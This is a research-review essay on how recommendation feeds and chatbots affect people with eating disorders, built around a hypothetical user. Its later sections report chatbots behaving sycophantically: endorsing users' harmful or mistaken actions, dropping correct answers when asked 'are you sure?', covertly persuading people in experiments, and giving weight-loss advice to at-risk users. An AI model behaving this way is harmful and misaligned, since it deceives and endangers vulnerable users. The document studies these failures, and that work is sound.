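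The feeds of people with eating disorders delivered 146% more appearance videos, 335% more dieting videos and 142% more exercise videos than other people's feeds, according to results quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an article by a psychotherapist. They also delivered 4,343% more toxic eating-disorder videos, or more than 44 times as many.

That last figure is for a rare kind of video. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a later study led by the same psychologist, also examined a month of TikTok data from 42 people with eating disorders, apparently the same group. They received an average of 5,871 videos each, of which 39, or about one in 150, had pro-eating-disorder tags. If the earlier ratio held, someone without an eating disorder would see roughly one a month. This estimate is rough because the two studies identified videos slightly differently and both could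 miss videos that lacked identifying tags.

Exposure also varied widely among the 42 participants. Half received fewer than 14 pro-eating-disorder videos in the month, while for one person such videos made up a fifth of the feed. For most of the group, ordinary dieting and appearance videos may matter more, because they are probably far more common and the feed delivers them at several times the usual rate.

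People with eating disorders "liked" these videos far less often than their feeds delivered them. In the 2026 review by Griffiths and colleagues, they were slightly more likely than other people to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that the software was responding to passive signals such as watch time. If so, Nora can't fix her feed just by withholding likes.

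The study shows that likes explain little of the difference between the feeds, but it can't show that the software overrode what people wanted. A like is a poor measure of choice, because someone can search for a video or watch it three times without liking it. The participants had also used TikTok before the month began, so the data don't show whether the videos or the interest came first.

The link with symptoms is also uncertain. In the 2024 study, people with more severe symptoms had feeds that leaned more heavily towards these videos. *Blurring the Boundaries* found no such link for pro-eating-disorder videos, but with only 42 participants it could have detected only a fairly strong one. If the 2024 analysis combined people with and without eating disorders, differences between the two groups could have produced much of the link it found.

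Time spent on the app doesn't seem to explain the difference. The people with eating disorders in the Melbourne study found it harder to stop using TikTok, but their data showed they used it about as much as the other participants. *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024), a survey of 230 students, also found no link between screen time and symptoms. Students who engaged more with videos about appearance and eating reported being recommended more of them, and students who reported more of these recommendations had more symptoms and compared themselves more with people they thought looked better. Because the survey relied on questionnaires, it can't establish the order of events.

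### Recovery videos in the same feed

*Blurring the Boundaries* gives Nora reason to be cautious about watching recovery videos to improve her feed. Participants who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating-disorder videos, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean that both counts ranked participants in exactly the same order). Heavy use of the app explained only some of this, since the correlation was still 0.81 after the researchers controlled for the total number of videos.

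A feed that predicts engagement is unlikely to separate recovery videos from pro-eating-disorder ones, because the same people are likely to watch both. Creators also mix the two, and about a quarter of the videos the researchers identified carried both recovery and pro-eating-disorder tags. The researchers watched 250 posts with recovery tags and judged that half contained something that reinforced the disorder, such as before-and-after pictures of bodies. The study didn't track which kind of video appeared first, so it doesn't show that watching recovery videos leads the feed to show pro-eating-disorder ones.

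In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) interviewed people aged 18 to 25 in the UK who had experienced disordered eating, and analysed the 17 interviews that dealt with TikTok's effects on them. Some participants had watched helpful videos about recovery and then received harmful ones. Others felt a strong urge to watch videos about eating disorders even when they expected them to be unhelpful, which the researchers call "morbid curiosity". One woman said that when she marked videos as "not interested", the app sometimes seemed to be working against her.

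Watch time can be a misleading measure of what people want to see, because they also watch out of morbid curiosity. If a woman can't look away from a video, her feed will show her another like it, even if she wishes she had never seen the first.

The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose those in which people talked about TikTok's effects. The paper also reports that participants felt led into "echo-chambers" of eating-disorder videos. Here the term is used loosely to mean a feed that keeps repeating one subject.

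Researchers at Loughborough, Bristol and Melbourne interviewed 31 UK adults with current or past eating disorders and heard a more mixed account. A 2026 Loughborough University press release, *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, reports that TikTok and Instagram repeatedly drew participants back to weight-loss and beauty posts, even when they were looking for help with recovery. Some felt "bombarded" with advertisements for diets and fitness after engaging with posts about eating disorders.

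Many of the same people found practical advice on recovery and messages of self-compassion on these platforms. Some saved encouraging posts to look at on bad days. To shape their feeds, they also blocked content that upset them, unfollowed accounts and reported advertisements. Paula Saukko, who led the study, writes in *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* that the study doesn't show that social media causes eating disorders or that particular posts lead directly to relapse.

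### Meta's study of teenagers on Instagram

*Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a 2025 Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, describes an internal report in which Meta, Instagram's owner, compared the feeds of a much larger group. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then sampled by hand what those teenagers saw over three months.

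For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of the posts they saw were "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. That category covers posts about disordered eating and negative body image, but also posts that judge body types or prominently display chests, buttocks or thighs, so these figures don't show how many pro-eating-disorder posts the teenagers saw.

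Meta's researchers stressed that the finding is correlational, and noted that teenagers who already felt bad about their bodies might have been looking for such posts. They also grouped teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. A teenager might be in the unhappy group because of what the app had shown her, or she might have seen more of these posts because she was unhappy and lingered over them.

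The unhappy group also saw more of other disturbing material, including posts about risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering. This material made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the rest. An explanation that deals only with body image would therefore miss part of the difference between the groups.

Tests with new accounts avoid one of these problems, because a new account has no history of illness or unhappiness for the software to detect. The advocacy group Media Matters opened a TikTok account and searched for phrases about losing weight, and within a few days its feed had filled with pro-eating-disorder videos. Accountable Tech, another campaigning organisation, reports in *Scary Feeds The Reality of Teen Accounts* that Instagram recommended posts about body image and disordered eating to four of its five test accounts for teenagers. These tests show that a feed can quickly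 deliver such material to someone with no history on the platform. But they used only six accounts in total, all run by critics of the companies, so they give little evidence of how often this happens to ordinary users.

### Do feeds lead people down rabbit holes?

Critics of recommendation feeds often make the stronger claim that feeds lead people step by step to more extreme material than they would have looked for. This is called the "rabbit hole", and most of the argument about it has concerned politics on YouTube. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube's recommendations might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". In 2019 YouTube changed its software to recommend less borderline material. The two YouTube studies described next used data from after that change, so they can't show whether she was right about the earlier system.

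In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) paid 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded, between July and December 2020, which videos they watched and which ones YouTube recommended. The researchers counted a rabbit hole when someone followed a recommendation to an extremist or "alternative" channel that was more extreme than the one they were watching, and was not subscribed to that channel or any other of its type.

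Such events made up 0.01% of all video visits and happened to 3% of participants. No more than about half of the people who watched these channels subscribed to the channel in question or a similar one, but these subscribers accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels and 85% of views of extremist ones. About half of all views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, such as a search engine or another social network.

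The strict definition leaves out part of the process it is meant to measure. If a recommendation introduced someone to an extremist channel in 2018 and he subscribed, his visits in 2020 count as his own choice. Chen and colleagues call their figure a lower bound and accept that the people most at risk may have been radicalised before 2019. On a platform as large as YouTube, 3% of users would also be many people.

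Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, came closer to separating the feed's effect from the user's own choices. They gave four automated accounts (bots) the same 60 videos from a real person's viewing history, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: one always took the top recommendation beside the video, one picked at random from that list, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers did this for 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right channels.

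On average, the bots that relied on recommendations saw less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The gap was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. If anything, YouTube's recommendations were drawing those viewers back towards the mainstream.

The researchers also tested how long an old interest continues to affect recommendations. Some bots watched 30 far-right videos, then switched to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the list beside the video within 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to adjust when bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching. This is encouraging for people who want a different feed, if they can avoid the old material while the software adjusts. TikTok's "For You" page is more like the homepage, where the old recommendations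 lasted longer.

However, real people don't choose videos at random. A man who wants far-right videos can always pick the one extreme video from among 20 moderate ones, and a bot that follows a rule won't reproduce this. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the whole gap between users and bots to the users' preferences, which they take as given. Their experiment shows what YouTube recommends to someone with a certain taste, but not whether earlier recommendations helped to form that taste.

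Two teams of academics worked with Meta around the 2020 US election to run experiments that changed real users' feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), cut the posts that users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

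Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to create rabbit holes deliberately in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and controlled what it recommended to nearly 9,000 people in four experiments. Slanted recommendations had little effect on political opinions. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the study can't rule out slower changes.

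Together, these results are strong evidence against the idea that a feed quickly changes a typical user's politics. They are less informative about the effects of years of use, or about effects on the very small group who watch most of the extremist videos. In Chen and colleagues' data, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, so an average over everyone could easily miss an effect on that group.

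### Why politics may not settle the matter for eating disorders

The political experiments mostly measured opinions, but a video can hurt Nora without changing her opinions if it leads her to compare her body with the one on the screen. In Blackburn and Hogg's experiment, less than ten minutes of pro-anorexia videos slightly lowered women's body image, while in Liu and colleagues' experiment, 23 minutes of slanted recommendations barely changed political views. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Blackburn and Hogg compared harmful videos with videos about animals and cooking, whereas Liu and colleagues varied the slant of political videos. Still, the results make it risky to assume that feeds affect body image in the same way as political views.

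Mainstream content also differs by subject. YouTube may lead a far-right viewer to ordinary news by steering him towards popular videos, but a feed that steers Nora from pro-anorexia clips towards popular ones may show her diets, workouts and admired bodies. In the interview studies that Griffiths and colleagues review, people with eating disorders describe such respectable, aspirational material as a large part of the problem.

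Companies also find harmful body-image content harder to recognise than political extremism. Researchers can list extremist channels, and YouTube has tried to recommend borderline material less. On Instagram, most "eating disorder adjacent" posts break no rule. Meta's researchers found that the company's existing tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive material that the researchers thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Those tools were designed to catch rule violations, so the high miss rate is less surprising, but it means a safeguard that works for politics may not exist for body image.

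The most important distinction is between learning a person's tastes and changing them. If YouTube merely learns that a man likes extremist videos and supplies them, the company's defenders can reasonably say that the feed didn't make him an extremist. That defence is much weaker for eating disorders. A preoccupation with thin bodies can be part of the illness, so a feed that caters to it without changing it may still help keep someone ill, and that person may be trying to get rid of the preoccupation.

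The size of the effect on eating disorders is still unknown, because the reassuring results come from research on a different subject and nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on this one. Researchers couldn't ethically fill patients' feeds with harmful videos, but a platform could remove most dieting and appearance videos from the feeds of half the volunteers in a trial and follow everyone's symptoms for several months. Meta's election studies show that a company can change feeds for research on this scale. If symptoms eased in the group with fewer of these videos, that would be good evidence that the feed had been helping to maintain the symptoms, whether or not it had created the interest in dieting and appearance.

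## Why do chatbots affirm users, and what does affirmation do to people?

Researchers have repeatedly changed how a chatbot replies and measured the effect on its users, but nobody has changed patients' feeds to see whether their symptoms ease. Most of the chatbot experiments concern quarrels and politics rather than eating disorders. They give good evidence that one agreeable conversation can make people more certain that they are right, and much weaker evidence about what months of such conversations do.

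### Learning agreement from human ratings

Nora's chatbot may have tended to praise people before she used it. During training, developers show raters two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They train a second program to predict these choices by giving each reply a score, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, agreement raises the score, although nobody intended to reward it.

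Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose two replies to Nora are equally good except that one agrees with her and the other challenges her, and raters choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. Many scoring programs use the same curve as the DeepMind model of clicks, which would give the agreeing reply a score 0.4 higher. A chatbot adjusted only to get the highest score would agree every time, not 60% of the time. Real chatbots don't agree every time because developers limit how far the adjustment can move them from their earlier behaviour.

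Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem human ratings explain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Characterizing the spiral* (2026), a paper on delusions associated with chatbots, calls the link with human ratings a hypothesis. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tests models at several stages of training, disputes that link. Models also learn from human writing, in which people flatter each other, so ratings may strengthen an existing tendency.

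In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some of the company's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

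The episode shows that a company can make a chatbot more sycophantic by accident and that satisfied users won't necessarily reveal the mistake. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and thought the combination might have caused the problem.

### Instructions, conversation and memory

Companies also give their chatbots written instructions that users don't normally see. For example, a company might tell a companion chatbot to behave like a devoted friend. Users can add their own instructions. Instructions alone can make a large difference to how a chatbot responds. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) instructed the same model to validate some people's political views and question other people's.

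How much a model affirms users can even depend on how they reach it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares four models' replies in their ordinary apps with their replies through the direct connection that programmers use. One plausible reason for the difference is the instructions that companies add to their apps, though apps can also differ in memory and settings.

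A warm persona can still disagree with Nora, for example by telling her kindly that she is in danger. It is more likely to agree with her when its role calls for loyalty. The best friend who always takes your side is a familiar character in fiction and online writing, and a model that continues a conversation in that character's voice will probably take Nora's side too.

A chatbot writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation, so earlier messages affect later replies. By the tenth message, Nora may have stated her belief several times, and the chatbot may have agreed several times. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured the effect of repetition with exam-style questions. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered correctly even after they swapped the answer options, to be fairly sure it could identify the right answer. They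 then counted how often a user's wrong opinion changed the model's answer. All three models changed their answers more often when the user expressed the opinion over several rounds than when the user expressed it once.

Users can change a chatbot's answer without stating an opinion. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier test of ten models in which asking only "are you sure?" reversed 46% of their answers on average. Nora could get a chatbot to withdraw a sensible warning just by asking whether it was sure.

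Memory can carry these effects into later conversations. Many chatbots store notes about their users and add them to new chats, so Nora's next conversation may already include a note about how much she values discipline. In the MIT research on personalisation that Shomik Jain worked on, a stored user profile made models more agreeable than anything else tested did. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also found that models deferred to users more often when given a description of them. But OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases and that the company had no evidence of a general effect. A note that Nora has been treated for anorexia might even lead to more careful replies.

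These causes can be very hard to tell apart in a real conversation. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who talked at length with ChatGPT-4o after taking several drugs. The chatbot gave some cautious advice, such as not leaving his job without a plan, but mostly supported his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening. The transcript doesn't show him asking for support, though he might have asked in another chat that the doctors couldn't see. He later gave the same prompt to a different model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. This suggests that the models differ, but the single prompt left out the long conversation that may have shaped ChatGPT's replies.

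### How often chatbots affirm people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the largest comparison of chatbot responses with human advice. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a chatbot would accept a false statement, such as a wrong capital city. Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure affirmation of the user, which can occur even when the chatbot disagrees with what the user wrote. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it has both contradicted and flattered them.

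The researchers tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and downloadable models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They calculated how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models did so 49% more often (48% in one passage).

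That number seems to be a difference in percentage points, which would put the models at nearly 90%. A literal reading would put them at about 58%. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that individual models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum's voters had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The researchers then gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception, illegality and self-harm, and the models endorsed 47% of them on average.

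That last figure counts only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, so it doesn't mean that chatbots approve of nearly half of all harmful plans. The typical model took a clear side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements and explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the whole set. The everyday advice figures have the same limitation, because the typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. However, leaving out neutral replies may hide some affirmation. When the researchers showed people neutral replies, many took them as approval.

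The human comparison is also limited because Reddit voters are strangers giving a verdict in public, and a friend who answered the same question in private might be gentler. Cheng and colleagues checked their results against judgements from paid online workers, but these were strangers too. Members of Nora's forum would presumably endorse her plan to restrict far more readily than Reddit voters would. The study therefore shows that chatbots affirm people more than ordinary strangers do, but it doesn't show that they affirm people more than a community formed around the belief would.

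Several of the 11 models are now old, and newer ones are not necessarily less sycophantic. Vladimir Gubailovsky's TechInsider article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (title translated from Russian) describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses in language models over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that grew worse. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* covers ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and again uses posts by people whom Reddit voters had judged to be at fault. Comparable figures for the most capable models of late 2026 do not seem to exist yet.

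Comparing rates across studies is risky. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research in which phrasing the user's message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changed the measured level of sycophancy. It also warns that researchers usually have another language model judge the replies without checking whether people would agree, a check that Cheng and colleagues did make.

### What one agreeable reply does in a quarrel

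Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel that Reddit voters had judged to be their fault. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it live with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

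| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, after endorsement compared with criticism | Willingness to repair, after endorsement compared with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral wording | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

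The effects were smallest in the live conversations, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels and care more about the other person. Still, a full point on a seven-point scale is a large change after one conversation. After criticism, 75% of participants' messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after endorsement. One reason may be that the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

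These differences don't show how much harm the endorsement did by itself, because no group received a neutral reply. If criticism made people doubt themselves and endorsement had no effect, the results would look the same. The experiments also measured people's intentions about a quarrel immediately after the reply, not whether they later apologised.

Warm wording made no significant difference to either outcome. People who read a friendly, human-sounding endorsement felt no more in the right than people who read a flat, machine-like one. In these experiments, the harm came from approving of the action, and a kind tone did not add to it. A chatbot that dropped its friendly manner but still praised Nora's self-control would probably be no safer, but one that kindly acknowledged her shame while questioning her plan might be.

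### Human or machine, partial or objective

In the experiment with labels, half the participants believed that another person had written the reply and half believed that an AI system had, though software wrote all the replies. People trusted the supposed human more, rated the reply as better and were more willing to return for advice, but the label made no significant difference to how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

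*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a separate study that found the same for politics. More than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label.

These results make it harder to dismiss an affirming chatbot just because Nora knows it is a machine, but they don't show that it can replace her forum. The experiment used the label to test whether being human adds something to a single reply from an anonymous stranger. It didn't test most of what makes a community matter to its members. Forum members remember Nora, tell her about their own lives and may think less of her if she gives up.

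Apparent objectivity may matter more than the label. In the same experiment, endorsement had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as more objective, making them feel more in the right and less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity but did not vary it, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Participants may have called the adviser objective because they were pleased to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

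People also seem bad at noticing when a chatbot is taking their side. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants rated the endorsing AI and the criticising AI as equally objective. Some described the endorsing one as "fair" or "honest" even when it had only repeated their own view. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic about morality. *Technological folie à deux* adds that people take a confident tone as a sign that the speaker knows the answer, though a chatbot can sound just as confident when it is wrong.

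This distinguishes the chatbot from the forum, whose members openly favour one side. Even Nora might allow for that bias when they agree with her. A chatbot has no visible illness or loyalty to the group, so she may take its agreement as an outside opinion. If the link with objectivity is causal, one endorsing reply from a seemingly neutral chatbot could influence her more than the same words from someone she knows to be pro-ana, though nobody has yet tested that comparison.

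### Firmer opinions and flattering facts

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments in which Rathje and colleagues studied the political opinions of 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and moved on to abortion, immigration and healthcare.

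Talking with the validating chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while talking with the questioning chatbot did the opposite. Validation also led people to rate themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Unlike the experiments on quarrels, this research included a control group that talked about an unrelated topic, which makes it easier to separate the effects of agreement and challenge.

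In the third experiment, which used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, some chatbots supplied facts along with their agreement or disagreement, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason that opinions became more extreme and more certain, while validation was the main reason that people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that finds new arguments for Nora's belief may therefore be more dangerous to her than one that only compliments her, although the compliments may be why she returns.

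Rathje and colleagues warn that people's preference for agreeable chatbots may create AI "echo chambers". They use the term loosely, but one of their results comes closer to Nguyen's stricter meaning. Participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they discounted a source because it challenged them. However, the agreeable chatbot hadn't taught them to do this, and they were judging what a chatbot had just told them rather than rejecting all outsiders.

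*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a conflicting result. Its researchers told a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on subjects such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The weakening conversations made people less confident for up to 21 days, but the strengthening ones had no detectable effect. The choice of topics or the wording of the chatbot's instructions might explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that either does. Both teams found that being challenged lowers confidence, so the evidence for that is stronger than the evidence that agreement raises it.

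### Coming back for more

People like being agreed with, which gives companies a reason not to reduce sycophancy. In the quarrel experiments, participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, trusted the chatbot's ability and integrity more, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Cheng and colleagues fear a loop in which satisfied users give high ratings and developers train the next model on those ratings. OpenAI's 2025 update shows that this can happen.

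Frequent use could also change how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations, including a three-week study of a representative sample of Americans. The sycophantic chatbot immediately provided the emotional support and boost to self-esteem that people usually look for in others, and human company came to seem harder work and less rewarding. If this also holds for people with eating disorders, Nora might pull away from her parents because talking to them felt tiring by comparison, even if the chatbot never turned her against them.

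In a 2025 trial, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less time with other people. In an accompanying analysis of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of heavy users.

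The researchers did not assign how much participants used the chatbot, so the trial can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Most of the wider research has the same problem. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, found 119 articles on such harms, 36 of them about dependence. Problematic use, in which people become emotionally reliant on a chatbot and show signs of withdrawal, is correlated with symptoms of mental illness, but the correlation doesn't show which came first.

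People can also become dependent on a chatbot that isn't sycophantic. Nora could get into the habit of using one that never flattered her, simply because it is available at three in the morning. Shah and Morrin's patient, who had used AI reliably for years and come to trust it, recalled that the conversation was "never-ending because the computer can always reply". He felt attached to the AI and began to ignore his family, friends and doctors. He had also taken a large amount of drugs, which the doctors consider the more likely cause of his illness.

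### Chatbots that weaken beliefs

Conversations with chatbots can also make people less sure of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then answered those reasons. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that evidence could do little to change them.

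A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (2026), investigated why the conversations work. When the researchers removed the chatbot's instruction to persuade but still let it supply relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points. When they told participants that the AI would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably smaller than the usual effect. Most of the effect also remained when the replies were about half as long. The effect was much smaller only when the chatbot tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

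These findings fit the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which one-sided facts made opinions more extreme. Chatbots seem to influence people largely through the information they supply, whichever side it supports. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They instructed some chatbots to argue against the theory and others to argue for it. Both substantially changed people's beliefs, and the chatbots arguing against the theory were not consistently more persuasive.

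Participants found the chatbots that promoted conspiracies more trustworthy, informative and collaborative than those that argued against them. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the chatbots to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

A rule against false statements would protect Nora only partly. Accurate information can correct her if she thinks restricting food is harmless, but a chatbot could praise eating less without saying anything false. Participants in these experiments had also agreed to discuss a disputed claim with a chatbot whose replies the researchers controlled, whereas Nora chooses what to tell hers and may never describe her belief as something to debate.

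### Does influence build up slowly?

The most direct test of slow persuasion is a field experiment from November 2026. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had the ordinary chatbot and then one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

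Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the political danger, because researchers assigned people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in daily life.

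This is strong evidence that small hidden arguments in everyday use don't necessarily add up to a large change, but it applies less to Nora. An economic policy may seldom come up when someone asks for recipes or help with an email, whereas Nora returns to the same belief night after night. She starts the conversation and wants to have it, so the obstacle that reassures Velez and colleagues doesn't apply to her. The covert chatbot also argued against people's views, while Nora's supports a view she already holds.

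The open conversation isn't a good model for her either, because it involved an opposing view to change. Agreement can't convert someone who is already convinced, but it could make her more certain or more willing to act. A yes-or-no question about her opinion wouldn't measure either change.

A large immediate effect may also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot set up to persuade them. A month later, 36% to 42% of the change GPT-4o had produced remained. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about eight points would be left after a month, still far more than the covert chatbot produced in two months.

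Because the effect of each conversation fades, repetition can add only so much. Suppose an agreeable conversation raises Nora's certainty by 10 points and 40% of any increase remains a month later. With one conversation a month, her certainty is 10 points above its starting level after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and the increase never reaches 17. With one every night, the effect has much less time to fade and her certainty could climb higher, though it might not if hearing the same arguments again adds less each time. The political experiments don't show which is more likely, because no participant spent eight weeks with a chatbot that agreed with a belief they held about themselves.

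## How do chatbots respond to people with eating disorders?

Researchers usually test how chatbots respond to someone like Nora without involving real patients, because it would be unethical to show patients harmful replies. Instead, they write the user's messages themselves, take them from a forum or have a language model play the user. These studies can show what a chatbot writes, but they rarely show what happens to the person who reads it.

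### Information, endorsement and role-play

Nora could get a harmful reply in three ways. She might ask for a diet plan without mentioning her illness, and the chatbot might give her the plan it would give anyone. She might say that eating less proves her self-control, and the chatbot might agree. Or she might pick a companion-app persona that someone has written as a strict weight-loss coach, which urges her to restrict her eating before she has said what she believes.

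News coverage of chatbots and eating disorders often treats three behaviors as one: agreeing with the user, giving her a diet plan, and playing a coach character. Only the agreement is sycophancy. A diet plan can be accurate and still harm a user who hasn't mentioned her eating disorder. A coach character expresses the opinions its writer gave it, whatever the user believes. A chatbot can do well on one of these and badly on another.

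### Ordinary advice for the wrong reader

The best-known case of a chatbot giving harmful information involved Tessa, which belonged to a charity, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). In 2023, NEDA closed the American helpline it had run for more than 20 years and planned to offer Tessa in its place (KFF Health News, *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*). According to Fortune (2023), the helpline's six employees and about 200 volunteers had dealt with nearly 70,000 people in the previous year, and the burnt-out staff had decided to unionise. NEDA denied that its decision was related to the union.

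Sharon Maxwell, an activist, then complained publicly that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice. She argued that such advice worsens an eating disorder, even though it may sound harmless to most people. Fortune reports that the psychologist Alexis Conason got similar replies when she tried Tessa. NEDA announced on 30 May that it was disabling Tessa indefinitely, according to Michigan Public (2023).

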